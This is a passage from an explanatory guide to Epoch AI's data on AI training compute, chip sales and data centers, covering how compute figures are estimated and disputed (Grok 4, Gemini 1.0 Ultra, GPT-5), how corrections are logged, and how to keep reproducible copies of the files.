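Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute from the remaining models. On average the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. For Alibaba's Qwen-2 the method gave 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP against a true value of 3.0 × 10²⁴, while the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was too high by a factor of 4.6. The error range is rough because the published table has only seven comparisons, and Llama 3.1-405B appears in two of them.

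The larger concern is that developers learn to get better scores from the same amount of compute, so a curve fitted to older models overestimates the compute used to train a newer one. Epoch AI tried to limit this by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It didn't estimate compute for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, because the model came out later than the others and the result would probably have been too high. It also leaves out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores depend on the compute they use to answer as well as the compute used to train them.

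Studies of how benchmark scores depend on training compute have to exclude estimates inferred from those scores, as Epoch AI advises, because including them would be circular. Suppose a model scores 70% and the fitted curve reaches 70% at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI enters 3 × 10²⁵ as the model's compute. If a researcher then plots the model's score against that estimate, the point falls on the curve because the estimate was read from it. Adding many such points makes the relationship look tighter than the evidence supports. It also hides efficiency gains, because the method assumes that new models are about as efficient as old ones.

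A filter by estimation method should exclude every record that lists benchmarks among its methods. Excluding only those that list benchmarks alone would keep mixed cases such as Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Mistral Large 2. For Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Epoch AI combined benchmark scores with hardware details.

### Grok 4 from public statements

The method is much harder to apply when a developer describes a model's compute as a multiple of an earlier model's instead of giving the inputs. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a figure for its training compute. Epoch AI estimates that compute at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run in September 2026.

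The calculation can start from Epoch AI's estimate of 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Grok 2, which itself depends partly on statements by xAI and Musk. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* quotes Musk as writing that Grok 3's pretraining used ten times as much compute as Grok 2, which gives 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI lists 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3, about 15 times its Grok 2 figure. Musk has also used a multiple of 15, though he may have been referring to the number of chips.

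The step from Grok 3 to Grok 4 is the least certain, because xAI described it in several ways:

- At the launch, Musk called Grok 4 "100 times more training than Grok 2", as quoted by R&D World. Taken literally, this gives 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six times Epoch AI's figure.
- In the launch recording, transcribed as *Elon Musk's Gives AI Updates!!!* (2025), a second speaker explained that the increase from Grok 2 to Grok 3 was in pretraining, while the increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4 went into reasoning and reinforcement learning.
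- Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reported that xAI used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3.
- The company's own announcement, xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), describes reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs.

If the tenfold increase applied only to reinforcement learning, the total depends on how much reinforcement learning Grok 3 had. Until recently, most language models used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for later training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). At that ratio, a tenfold increase would bring reinforcement learning to a tenth of pretraining, for a total of 4.6 × 10²⁶ × 1.1 = 5.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This matches Epoch AI's total, although Epoch AI may have reached it another way. If reinforcement learning had used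 as much compute as pretraining, the total would be 9.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Chip time provides a separate check. For its estimate of Grok 4's electricity use, Epoch AI assumed 246 million H100-hours, based on what it knew about Grok 3 and a guess at how far xAI had scaled up. This equals running all 200,000 chips for 51 days. An H100 can do about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per second, so the maximum for that time is 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Reaching 5 × 10²⁶ would require 57 percent utilization, above the typical range of 30 to 50 percent, which would give 2.6 × 10²⁶ to 4.4 × 10²⁶. Training in 8-bit could explain the difference, because it doubles the H100's peak speed, but xAI did not mention the number format in its announcement.

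Outside commentators have argued that xAI's statements fit a total of 3 × 10²⁶ to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP better. They estimate that Grok 3's pretraining took three months on 100,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization, or about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which agrees with ten times Grok 2's compute. The cluster could not have had 200,000 chips for most of that run. According to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, doubling the cluster took another 92 days after the first stage, and Grok 3's pretraining was over by January 2025.

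These commentators then point to a launch slide that seems to show the same amount of pretraining for Grok 3 and Grok 4, with an equal amount of reinforcement learning added for Grok 4. They think "equal" refers to chip time. If chips were three to four times less efficient during reinforcement learning, that phase would add about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for a total near 4 × 10²⁶. One commentator suggested a fivefold drop in efficiency, because xAI charged five times as much for text the model writes as for text it reads. That would make the total about 3.6 × 10²⁶.

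The two sides disagree mainly about utilization. Three months on 100,000 chips is about 216 million chip-hours, and an equal amount of reinforcement learning would double that to 432 million. The commentators therefore assume much more chip time than Epoch AI, but an average utilization of only about 26 percent. Epoch AI's own lower range for reinforcement learning supports the commentators on the direction of the difference. However, a price ratio is weak evidence for the size of the difference, and both the three months and the 40 percent are assumptions.

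A total of 3 × 10²⁶ to 4 × 10²⁶ is 1.25 to 1.7 times lower than Epoch AI's figure, which would be well within even a Confident interval. The choice matters more for other quantities. Epoch AI calculated Grok 4's electricity use, 310 gigawatt-hours, from the 246 million chip-hours, so the electricity estimate can't be used to confirm the chip time. Using 432 million chip-hours would raise the electricity estimate to about 540 gigawatt-hours, even though the FLOP estimate would fall.

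### Gemini 1.0 Ultra and two chip counts

Google trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra, its largest model of 2023, on its own TPUv4 chips, but Epoch AI notes that Google did not report exactly how many. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Google had gathered 77,000 chips for the Gemini effort, while SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, suggested 57,344, in 14 groups of 4,096.

A TPUv4 has a peak speed of 275 × 10¹² FLOP/s. At 40 percent utilization and 30 days to a month, the totals are:

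| Chips | 3 months | 4 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57,344 | 4.9 × 10²⁵ | 6.5 × 10²⁵ | 9.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 77,000 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 8.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |

The choice of chip count changes the result by a factor of 1.34, less than the factor of two from choosing six months instead of three. The higher count may be too high, because the chips gathered for the whole Gemini effort were not necessarily all used for the Ultra model.

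For one model, Epoch AI lists 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which combines hardware and benchmark estimates, and links to a notebook with the calculation. A commentator found that the notebook's text gave a training time of three to six months, while its code used one to six. Correcting the code to match the text raised the hardware estimate from 6 × 10²⁵ to 1 × 10²⁶. The commentator also thought the assumed utilization of 40 to 60 percent was too high, and settled on 8 × 10²⁵. Checking only the final multiplication would have missed the mismatch, so when a record links to a notebook, it is worth comparing the ranges in the code with those in the text.

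### When the order is more certain than the figures

Epoch AI and the commentators who dispute its Grok 4 estimate agree that Grok 4 used more compute than Grok 3. Epoch AI estimates 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 and 4.6 × 10²⁶ for Grok 3, while the commentators estimate about 4 × 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁶. If both models had the same amount of pretraining and Grok 4 had more reinforcement learning, then Grok 4 used more compute, regardless of the exact amounts.

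Epoch AI thinks GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although the exact numbers are uncertain. It argues that new reinforcement learning techniques let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training could match one with $200 million of pretraining and the same later training. Applying these techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments, training data and time, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors to release a model soon. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI instead extended the later training of a smaller model.

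This argument only has to show that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, so it doesn't need a FLOP figure for GPT-5. If GPT-5 used a third of GPT-4.5's compute, the estimate for either model could be off by a factor of two without reversing the order. An error shared by both estimates, such as assuming too high a utilization, would again cancel out.

The figures for GPT-4.5 alone are much less settled. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, inferred from benchmark scores. Calculating from the ranges for the model's chips and training time, at 40 percent utilization, gives about 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about two to nine times as much. Epoch AI considers the evidence about the cluster and training time better than the evidence about total FLOP.

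The choice between these two estimates affects how confident we can be that GPT-4.5 used more compute than GPT-5. Epoch AI says in its GPT-5 article that most leading models released since GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute, or 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If GPT-5 used nearly that much, GPT-4.5 would still be clearly ahead under the hardware estimate, but the two would be about equal under the benchmark estimate. The case for the order therefore depends more on the hardware evidence and Epoch AI's account of OpenAI's incentives than on the number in the list.

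The comparison also depends on what counts as training compute. Epoch AI compares only the final training runs. It thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 if experiments count too, since OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also raises the possibility that a larger model generates training data for a smaller one. If OpenAI did this for GPT-5, and the larger model's training counted toward GPT-5's total, the order could reverse.

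## Finding out whether a figure has been corrected

The AI models database has a changelog, a dated public list of changes, but it is little help in tracing a correction to a model's figure. In a copy from 25 May 2026, Epoch AI's changelog has three entries, all about documentation and presentation. None of them gives a new compute, parameter or dataset figure for any model:

- On 19 June 2024 Epoch AI restructured the documentation, revised the sections on estimating compute, parameters and dataset size, and gave the confidence labels their numerical definitions.
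- On 2 May 2025 it moved the most used columns to the left of the table, clarified which models count as frontier models, and changed the formula for training power draw to account for models trained before modern data centers.
- On 22 July 2025 it extended the documentation from notable models to all models.

The new power formula comes closest to a data revision because it probably changed some values for older models, but the entry doesn't list any models or any old or new values.

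The live page is still worth checking because it may have newer entries. But a model's figure may have changed even if the model isn't mentioned there.

The *Epoch Database Guide* has an earlier list of edits, from July 2023 to February 2024, which also includes no changes to individual compute figures. It covers new columns, the standardization of organization names, and a review of which models should count as notable.

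### How Epoch AI handles an error

The guide also gives the most detailed public account of how Epoch AI corrects a record. Someone who notices a mistake comments on the cell in Airtable, the online database software that holds the records. The comment should explain the reasoning and, ideally, include a better estimate. Whoever resolves the issue decides whether the comment or the existing value is right, updates the cell if necessary, and closes the thread.

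If nobody can supply a correct value, the record's confidence label changes to "Wrong" and the data team is supposed to be told. The record then disappears from the database's view of notable models until someone fixes it. That view also leaves out records that nobody has reviewed yet and smaller models that Epoch AI excludes to keep one model family from dominating the statistics, so a missing record doesn't prove there was an error.

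New evidence about an existing record goes through a similar process. If a reviewer doubts the evidence and the person who proposed it doesn't respond within a week, the reviewer can reject the change. Somebody may therefore have already challenged a figure that hasn't changed.

The database manager also arranges periodic spot checks, and reviewers record what they find. The guide does not mention publishing the results.

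This process leaves little public trace because the new value overwrites the old one. Suppose Epoch AI changes a record from 2 × 10²⁴ to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The next download has only the second figure, and the discussion stays in a closed comment thread in Airtable. Any "Wrong" label on the record disappears with the correction. Under the 2024 guide, Epoch AI saved a monthly backup of the full table, but to its own Google Drive.

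A correction is most likely to leave a trace in the notes field. Contributors are supposed to record their sources and arithmetic there, and to link to a notebook if the calculation has more than about five terms. They don't have to keep the previous calculation, so a note may explain the current figure without showing that there was an earlier one. Most compute figures probably have a note. In *CPSC 573 Final Project*, a student's profile of the data at the University of Calgary, Malik (2026) counted 1,613 compute notes and 1,379 compute figures in the March 2026 download.

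It is unclear how much of the 2024 process is still in use. Epoch AI says in its current overview that it will describe how it audits accuracy, but its page on recurring processes, *Database updates*, covers only new models, citation counts and the daily update of the download file. Epoch AI's documentation for biology models still includes the status "Wrong".

*Database updates* also mentions that Epoch AI often fills in a compute estimate some time after adding the model, which isn't a correction.

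### What the "Last modified" date can show

The download still had a "Last modified" column in March 2026. Malik found a date in all 3,237 rows of the all-models file, but the separate files for notable, frontier and large-scale models did not have the column, so anyone who wants the date has to download the full file. Epoch AI's field guide, in a copy from 27 November 2026, doesn't list the column, so users may not know that it exists.

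Any edit to a record resets this date, so it is mainly useful for ruling out a change. If a reader copied a compute figure on 1 June and the record's date is 12 March of the same year, nobody has edited the figure since the reader copied it.

A later date is much less informative. It could mean that Epoch AI corrected the compute figure, or that someone fixed a broken link or the spelling of an author's name. The column doesn't show which field changed, what the old value was, or why it changed. It also keeps only the latest date, so a minor edit in October replaces the date of a correction made in August.

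Automatic updates may make the date even less useful. A script refreshes citation counts at the start of each month, and 1,484 of the 3,731 records in the November field guide have a citation count. If Airtable treats the script's changes as edits, the dates on many of these records will move forward every month. Many records dated the first of the month would suggest this is happening.

On Epoch AI's *Downloads* page, the four model files had "Updated" dates between 16 and 24 November 2026, with no indication of what had changed. Because the dates differ, it is safer to compare an old copy of a file with a new copy of the same file than with one of the other three.

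### Where Epoch AI does log changes to figures

Epoch AI's records of chips and data centers are easier to check, although the logs differ in how much they include.

| Dataset | Where changes appear | Are changes to figures logged? | Latest entry found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | Changelog in the documentation | No | 22 July 2025 |
| AI Chip Sales | Changelog in the documentation | Yes, with reasons | 23 March 2026 |
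| AI Chip Owners | Changelog in the documentation | Yes, with reasons | 30 April 2026 |
| AI Chip Users | Changelog in the documentation | No revisions so far | 3 September 2026 |
| AI data centers | Separate updates page | Yes, with old and new values | 6 November 2026 |
| GPU clusters | Overview promises a changelog, but the documentation has none | No | None |

The difference may be partly because a single assumption in the chip data can affect a whole product line, while a correction to a model record usually concerns one row.

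### Trainium2 and Amazon's disclosure

The largest change in the chip sales log concerns Trainium2, an AI chip that Amazon designed. On 23 March 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate of the total number of chips from about 2.5 million to about 1.4 million, because Amazon had disclosed a figure.

Epoch AI's earlier method started from Project Rainier, a group of data centers that Amazon built for the AI developer Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales gives the inputs. Two sites, in Indiana and Mississippi, had about 714,000 and 320,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or 1.03 million together. To get from there to a total for all of Amazon, Epoch AI needed two more numbers:

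1. Project Rainier's share of the Trainium2 chips that Anthropic used, which it put at 70 to 85 percent.
2. Anthropic's share of all Trainium2 chips, which it put at 60 to 90 percent.

Dividing 1.03 million by the low ends of both ranges gives about 2.5 million chips, and using the high ends gives about 1.35 million. The result from the low ends matches the estimate that Epoch AI first published in January 2026, though it may have used somewhat different inputs then. Its simulation with the full ranges gives a central estimate of 1.9 million and a 90% interval from 1.3 to 2.7 million.

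On 5 February 2026 Amazon announced it had "1.4 million chips landed". If the estimates for the two sites are right, the sites held about 74 percent of all Trainium2 chips, close to the highest share the ranges allow. In that case, the first estimate was too high mainly because Epoch AI had assumed Amazon had many more chips elsewhere.

Amazon's word "landed" could mean delivered or already running, and its figure seems to describe early February rather than the end of December. Epoch AI still considers 1.4 million the best estimate for the end of 2025, with an error of perhaps 10 percent. It also states in the methodology that its first figure was about 1.8 times too high. The model database has no comparable public account of a corrected compute figure.

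The log entry came more than six weeks after Amazon's announcement, so the lack of a recent changelog entry doesn't mean the data includes the latest disclosures.

### Google's chips: more compute from almost the same number

On 29 January 2026, Epoch AI raised its estimate of the computing capacity of Google's TPU chips by 36 percent. It raised its estimate of the number of chips by only 5.28 percent and of their total cost by 2.73 percent.

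Epoch AI estimates the number of TPUs by dividing what Google spends on them by the average price. The spending estimate comes mostly from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies the chips to Google. The price is Broadcom's production cost plus its profit. If a chip costs Broadcom $1,000 to produce and the gross margin is 60 percent, Google pays $1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.60), or $2,500.

After feedback from experts, Epoch AI changed two sets of assumptions:

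- It lowered Broadcom's margin from 65–75 percent to 55–70 percent for the 2023 financial year, and from 50–70 percent to 50–65 percent for later years. Using the midpoints, the price of a chip that costs $1,000 to make falls from $3,333 to $2,667 in 2023, and from $2,500 to $2,353 afterwards. With lower prices, the same spending buys more chips.
- It assumed that Google moves to each new generation of TPU more quickly. Newer chips often cost more, so the same spending buys fewer of them, but each one can do much more computation. The median price in the current model is $2,700 for the v5e and $4,100 for its successor, the v6e.

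The two changes affect the number of chips in opposite directions, which helps explain why it barely changed. Compute per chip rose by about 29 percent (1.36 ÷ 1.0528). Someone who checked only the number of chips would have missed most of the revision.

### A bug in the Nvidia model

On the same day, Epoch AI reported a programming error in its Nvidia model. The code had used higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than Epoch AI intended. Since the model divides revenue by price, the estimated number of chips was too low.

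After Epoch AI corrected its prices, its estimate of the number of H100 and H200 chips exceeded what Nvidia appeared to have sold, based on Nvidia's disclosure. Epoch AI therefore raised its price assumptions slightly, and the total for these chips returned almost to its original value, so comparing the old and new totals would not have revealed either change.

Epoch AI's current model gives a total of 4.3 million H100 and H200 chips through October 2025, close to the 4 million, excluding China, that Nvidia's chief executive disclosed. Epoch AI used his figure to adjust the prices in the model, so the agreement is weaker evidence for the model than an independent match would be.

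Two other changes from that day could confuse anyone comparing individual rows. Epoch AI switched the table from a mix of financial quarters, half-years and other periods to calendar quarters, so rows from before and after the change may cover different months. It also changed how it models uncertainty in TPU and AMD prices, which affected the medians and intervals only slightly.

Individual rows can help date an estimate. For example, Epoch AI's row for the A100 chip in the third quarter of 2022 includes the text "Estimates generated on: 01-28-2026 12:48", which identifies the model run that produced the figure. This is more useful than a general modification date, but it doesn't show which inputs had changed since the previous run.

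The 18 June 2026 copy of the chip sales changelog ends in March, but the dataset was updated on 24 November, according to *AI chips*, Epoch AI's overview of its chip data. For a figure downloaded after June, the live changelog may therefore have relevant entries that the copy lacks.

### Chip owners and chip users

The chip owners log, for example, includes a correction from 15 April 2026. Epoch AI had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the category "Other", which is meant to contain what remains after subtracting the named owners, so it counted Oracle's chips twice. This added about 1 million H100-equivalents, or around 5 percent, to the total.

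The correction brought the total back in line with the chip sales data. Comparing totals that should match can therefore reveal errors in the chip data, even if the log doesn't list them.

Two weeks later Epoch AI added estimates of Nvidia chips smuggled into mainland China. That entry describes wider coverage and doesn't mean the earlier figures for other owners were wrong.

The changelog in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists only the initial release of 3 September 2026. Epoch AI directs readers to its code repository for the latest versions of the models, so a change could appear there first.

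Very small differences between figures may come from random sampling rather than a correction. For example, the documentation's text gives OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 a 90% interval of 1.24 to 2.17 million H100-equivalents, while the results panel gives 1.25 to 2.19 million. These estimates come from simulations that draw random values for uncertain inputs, and two runs of the same model can easily differ by this much.

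### Data centers and GPU clusters

The data center log is the most detailed, but it is easy to miss because Epoch AI doesn't mention it in the documentation overview. It is on a separate page, *AI data centers updates*, which had 404 entries after the 6 November 2026 update. A program generates the entries from the dataset, and they cover new sites and major changes to power, compute, cost and chip counts. The log separates "Revisions" from "Buildout progress".

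Huawei's data center in Wuhu, China, shows why it matters to separate buildout progress from revisions. On 1 November the estimate rose from 76,000 to 97,000 H100-equivalents, listed as buildout progress. Five days later it fell to 53,000, listed as a revision. Power barely changed, from 199 to 197 megawatts. Epoch AI had assumed the site had 100,700 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, but revised this to 22,800 of those and about 150,000 chips of three other types, a larger number of chips with much less total compute.

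An entry under "Revisions" may not be a correction. On 28 October, an entry under that heading raised the estimate for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, from 509,000 to 764,000 H100-equivalents. On 1 November, a buildout entry raised it to 1,019,000. Each entry added 100,800 Nvidia B300 chips, so the first may also have been new capacity, perhaps which Epoch AI had learned about late. The log lists the old and new values but not the reasons for the changes.

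Some errors are mentioned only in the methods text. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centers describes a calculation that put Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch AI had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and used the wrong formula. It is unclear whether the 1.5-gigawatt figure was ever in the public dataset.

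Corrections to GPU cluster figures are harder to follow. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data on GPU clusters* (2025) still promised a changelog, but a full copy of Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) from April has no changelog section. If a cluster's performance grows by more than 20 percent, or most of its chips change, Epoch AI creates a new record and links it to the old one through the fields "Builds Upon" and "Superseded by". Two figures for what looks like the same cluster may therefore both be correct, for different dates.

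Epoch AI also hides the names of Chinese clusters and rounds their numbers to one significant figure. A correction from 2,600 to 3,400 chips would not show, because both round to 3,000.

### Checking one doubtful figure

For a model's compute figure, the quickest order is this:

1. Note where the figure came from and when. A figure from an article or someone else's chart may be older than the article or chart itself.
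2. Download the current file of all models and find the record. Look for a second record with the same name, since Malik found 15 duplicate entries in the March file, and a correction may have reached only one of them.
3. Compare the figure, confidence label and estimation method with the earlier version. If the label is "Wrong", Epoch AI already knows about a problem, but the problem may be with the parameters or dataset size.
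4. Read the compute notes and repeat the arithmetic. If the notes lead to a different result from the recorded figure, someone may have updated one and not the other.
5. Check "Last modified". If the date is earlier than the day the figure was copied, the difference must come from the copying or from another source.
6. If the date is later, look for a saved copy of the data from before the edit and compare the two records.
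7. Check the changelog for a change in definitions or formulas that could explain the difference.

For a chip or data center figure, it makes sense to check the relevant log first, then the methodology and the individual row.

If the figure still looks wrong, Epoch AI asks readers to report mistakes to data@epoch.ai. A useful report includes the model, the column, the current value, the download date, a source and a corrected calculation. It also helps to ask whether the figure has changed before and what the earlier value was, because the comment thread that records this may still exist in Airtable.

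## Keeping a fixed version and reproducing a result

Epoch AI overwrites the public files of its model database as it adds and edits records, so anyone who wants others to be able to check a result has to save a copy of the file they used.

### What the license allows

Epoch AI publishes its data under the Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 license (CC BY 4.0). Anyone may copy, change and republish the data, even commercially, if they credit Epoch AI, link to the license and mention any changes they made.

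The license makes independent checking much easier. A researcher can post the exact file used in a paper alongside it, and a critic can publish an old copy to show that a figure has changed, both without asking Epoch AI for permission. The license is also irrevocable, so people could keep sharing the copies they already had even if Epoch AI closed the database or chose stricter terms.

According to its legal text, however, the Creative Commons license covers only rights that the licensor has authority to grant, and other people may have rights in the same material. The full model file has a column of paper abstracts, most of which Epoch AI presumably did not write, so a cautious republisher might leave that column out. Epoch AI's *AI Benchmarking Hub* (2024), a separate collection of test results, also includes data from outside projects, which remains under its original licenses.

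### One address for every version

Epoch AI updates the model data daily and keeps the full file at the same web address. Its documentation includes a short Python snippet that loads the file from that address. The snippet is handy for a first look, but it loads whatever the file contains on the day it runs. Epoch AI also offers a Python client, which keeps links between tables that the downloadable file loses, but it also reads live data, from Airtable.

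Only the access date in the suggested citation identifies the version. The citation entry for reference software gives July 2025 as the publication date, even when the access date is 19 June 2026. Later readers can use the access date to see which day's file they need, but they still have to find someone who saved it.

Epoch AI does not appear to publish numbered or archived versions of the model database. Its downloads page has only the four current files. The monthly backups described in the 2024 guide went to Epoch AI's own storage, so they are not a public archive. Epoch AI does keep fixed versions of some other data, such as its polling on AI use, which comes in separate files for March and July 2026.

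### Running an old program on new data

The live file gained 494 models and 50 compute figures between March 2026, when Malik saved a copy, and the November count. A program that read the file both times would have read different data, even with no change to its code. The 50 is a net change, so it doesn't show how many of the March figures Epoch AI had revised.

Limiting the program to models released before March 2026 would not restore the old data, because Epoch AI keeps adding older models and filling in missing figures.

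Column names change too. The column for model names was "System" in the 2024 guide and is now "Model". An undated copy on DataHub has a column called "Training dataset size (datapoints)", while the column in Malik's full file ends in "(total)". A program that looks up a missing column usually stops with an error. But the large-scale file from March still had the old column, with "(DEPRECATED)" added to its name, and a program that searches for part of a column name could use it without any warning.

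A change to the definition of a subset is even harder to notice. If Epoch AI narrowed its frontier file from models that ranked in the top 10 at release to those that ranked in the top 5, the program would run normally but on fewer models.

### Saving a copy and comparing it later

These steps are enough for most projects:

1. Download the file, put the date in its name and keep this original unedited. Save the documentation on the same day, since definitions can change.
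2. Calculate a checksum, a short string that depends on every character in the file. SHA-256 is a common method. If two files have the same checksum, they are almost certainly identical, so readers can use it to confirm that they have the right copy.
3. Write down the number of records, the number of compute figures and every filter, including dates, confidence labels, estimation methods and any excluded models.
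4. Save the sources for the most important figures. In March only 22 of the 3,237 records had an archived link, so the evidence for a figure can disappear even if the figure is safe.
5. To compare with a later file, match the records by model name and list the additions, removals and changed values.
6. Read the notes for each changed compute figure to see whether Epoch AI gives a reason.

*Data Dictionary*, the documentation for an outside project on historical models, follows much of this procedure. It gives the retrieval date (2 May 2026) and the location and size of the unedited copy (1,011 rows and 47 columns). It also describes every column the project calculated itself.

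Row counts can be misleading because some cells contain line breaks. Malik found 5,538 such cells in the March file. DataHub's *Epoch Data on AI Models* gives about 21,600 rows for the full file, but DataHub describes the database as having "over 2800" models, so the larger number is probably a count of lines of text. DataHub's copy also has no retrieval date, so it is weak evidence of what a figure was at any particular time.

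### When records don't match

Matching models by name can miss duplicates. The full file is supposed to include every model in the smaller files, but Malik found only 906 of the 981 notable models and 483 of the 491 large-scale models in it by name. Malik added 83 unmatched models to the full list, so any that were already there under slightly different names are counted twice.

If Epoch AI renames a record, a comparison by name shows one model removed and another added, and any change to the compute figure goes unnoticed. Similarly, if Epoch AI splits a model family's record into one for a small version and one for a large version, and the small one keeps the old name, the comparison shows a large drop in compute even though nobody corrected the estimate.

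Matching on more fields avoids confusing two models with the same name, but the match fails if any of those fields changes. *Data Dictionary* identifies a model by its name, organization and publication date. Epoch AI has standardized organization names, for example by changing "Google Research" to "Google". Under the 2024 guide, Epoch AI enters the 15th of the month if it doesn't know the day, and 1 July if it knows only the year. If it later replaces that placeholder with the exact date, the record no longer matches its earlier version.

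The columns Malik lists for the March file don't include a permanent ID. The safest approach is therefore to match records by name, then go through the rest by hand, using the source link, developer and parameter count to find likely pairs.

Comparisons of numbers should also allow for small differences. One table in Our World in Data's copy lists the model MiniMax-M3 with 428,000,000,000 parameters, while another lists it with 427,999,985,664, probably because the second table stores numbers less precisely. An exact comparison would report this as a change. Ignoring differences below 0.1 percent avoids the problem without hiding corrections that matter. The units also have to match, because Our World in Data's older tables list compute in petaFLOP (10¹⁵ FLOP), while Epoch AI's file uses FLOP.

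### Our World in Data's comparison for August 2026

Our World in Data checks daily for new versions of some of the files it uses. Its *Automatic snapshot updates* explains that a program compares checksums and file sizes, then proposes an update for staff to review if the data has changed. A separate program lists the differences between two versions.

Our World in Data's *data-diff* (2026), one of these lists, compares data on about 1,050 notable models retrieved on 19 August and 30 August 2026. Three models appeared (MiniMax-M3, LongCat-2.0 and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B) and one disappeared (DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813). The domain of a fifth model, Qwen 3.8 Max, changed from "Language" to "Multiple domains". No existing compute figure changed.

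| | 19 August | 30 August |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models from industry, 2026 | 56 | 58 |
| Large-scale models, all years | 526 | 527 |
| Large-scale models from China, all years | 202 | 203 |
| Growth of training compute since 2010 | 4.3× per year | 4.3× per year |
| Trend line at the start of 2010 | 1.71 × 10¹⁴ FLOP | 1.69 × 10¹⁴ FLOP |
| Trend line at the end of August 2026 | 5.54 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5.57 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

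The trend's growth rate, calculated from the ends of the line, did rise slightly, from 4.275× to 4.278× per year, but rounding hides the change. LongCat-2.0 accounts for it, because it was the only added or removed model with a compute figure. Its 1.008 × 10²⁵ FLOP is more than twice the trend line's value at its release date, so adding it raised the recent end of the line by about 0.6 percent.

LongCat-2.0 is also the only addition to the large-scale count, which requires a compute estimate of at least 10²³ FLOP. Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B isn't counted because it has no estimate, although its training compute probably meets the threshold. If the "A95B" in its name means 95 billion active parameters, training on about 175 billion tokens would reach the threshold, far fewer than the 35 trillion used for LongCat-2.0.

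The summary at the top of the comparison makes the differences sound more alarming than the details do. It lists differences in all six datasets and marks two as large because each lost a row, for the same DeepSeek model. In another dataset, only the access date had changed.

It is unclear why the DeepSeek model disappeared. Epoch AI may have renamed the record, merged it with another or decided the model was not notable. The record may still be in the full file, which this comparison doesn't cover.

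The comparison covers eight columns, none of which contains confidence labels, notes or estimation methods. If Epoch AI had changed a figure's label from Confident to Speculative during those eleven days, the comparison would not show it.

Eleven days are also too few to estimate how often Epoch AI corrects compute figures. If corrections among these models happened at random, at a steady average rate of three every eleven days (about 100 a year), there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in a given eleven-day period. If Epoch AI makes corrections in batches, for example after reviewing one developer's models, a quiet period is even weaker evidence. The result does show that daily updates don't necessarily change many existing figures each day.

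### Comparisons over longer periods

There doesn't seem to be a published comparison over a longer period, but Our World in Data may have the files to make one. It saves copies of source files in case the publisher changes or removes them. Its archived chart pages use data retrieved on 22 September 2025 and 7 March 2026, and its current chart uses data from 26 November 2026, so a comparison could cover 14 months.

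Our World in Data's *Access archived data* explains how to retrieve an old copy. The public code history has a small description file for each saved dataset, listing the dataset's checksum and size. The user finds the description file from the right date, copies the checksum and size into the current description file, and downloads the matching data. The instructions are for people who already have Our World in Data's software, so an outsider may have to do some setup or ask for the file.

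The "Retrieved on" date is the one to use for identifying the data behind these pages, because the other dates are easy to misread. Automatic updates save a new copy of the source file but overwrite the processed dataset without changing its version name, so five of the six datasets in the August comparison still have 12 March 2025 in their names. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025) has the same date in its file path, although its data was last updated on 4 September 2026. A page's archive date can also differ from the date of its data. For example, the page archived on 17 April 2026 uses the data from 7 March.

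Readers can quickly check the figures for a few models against older publications, without a saved file. In 2024 Epoch AI gave rounded figures of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Gemini Ultra, which agree with its later figures. The highest compute figure in Malik's March file is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's later figure for Grok 4. But these are some of the best-known records in the database, so they are weak evidence of how stable the others are.

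### Rechecking one record

Readers can usually check the arithmetic of a single record if the notes include the inputs. The compute figure for LongCat-2.0 equals 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion, so Epoch AI probably used 48 billion active parameters. Our World in Data's copy lists only the total of 1.6 trillion parameters, which would give a result 33 times too high. A saved copy therefore needs the notes as well as the numbers to allow this check.

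This check can confirm that the figure follows from the inputs, but not that the inputs are right. A small error could matter here, because the estimate is only 0.8 percent above the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Rerunning a trend

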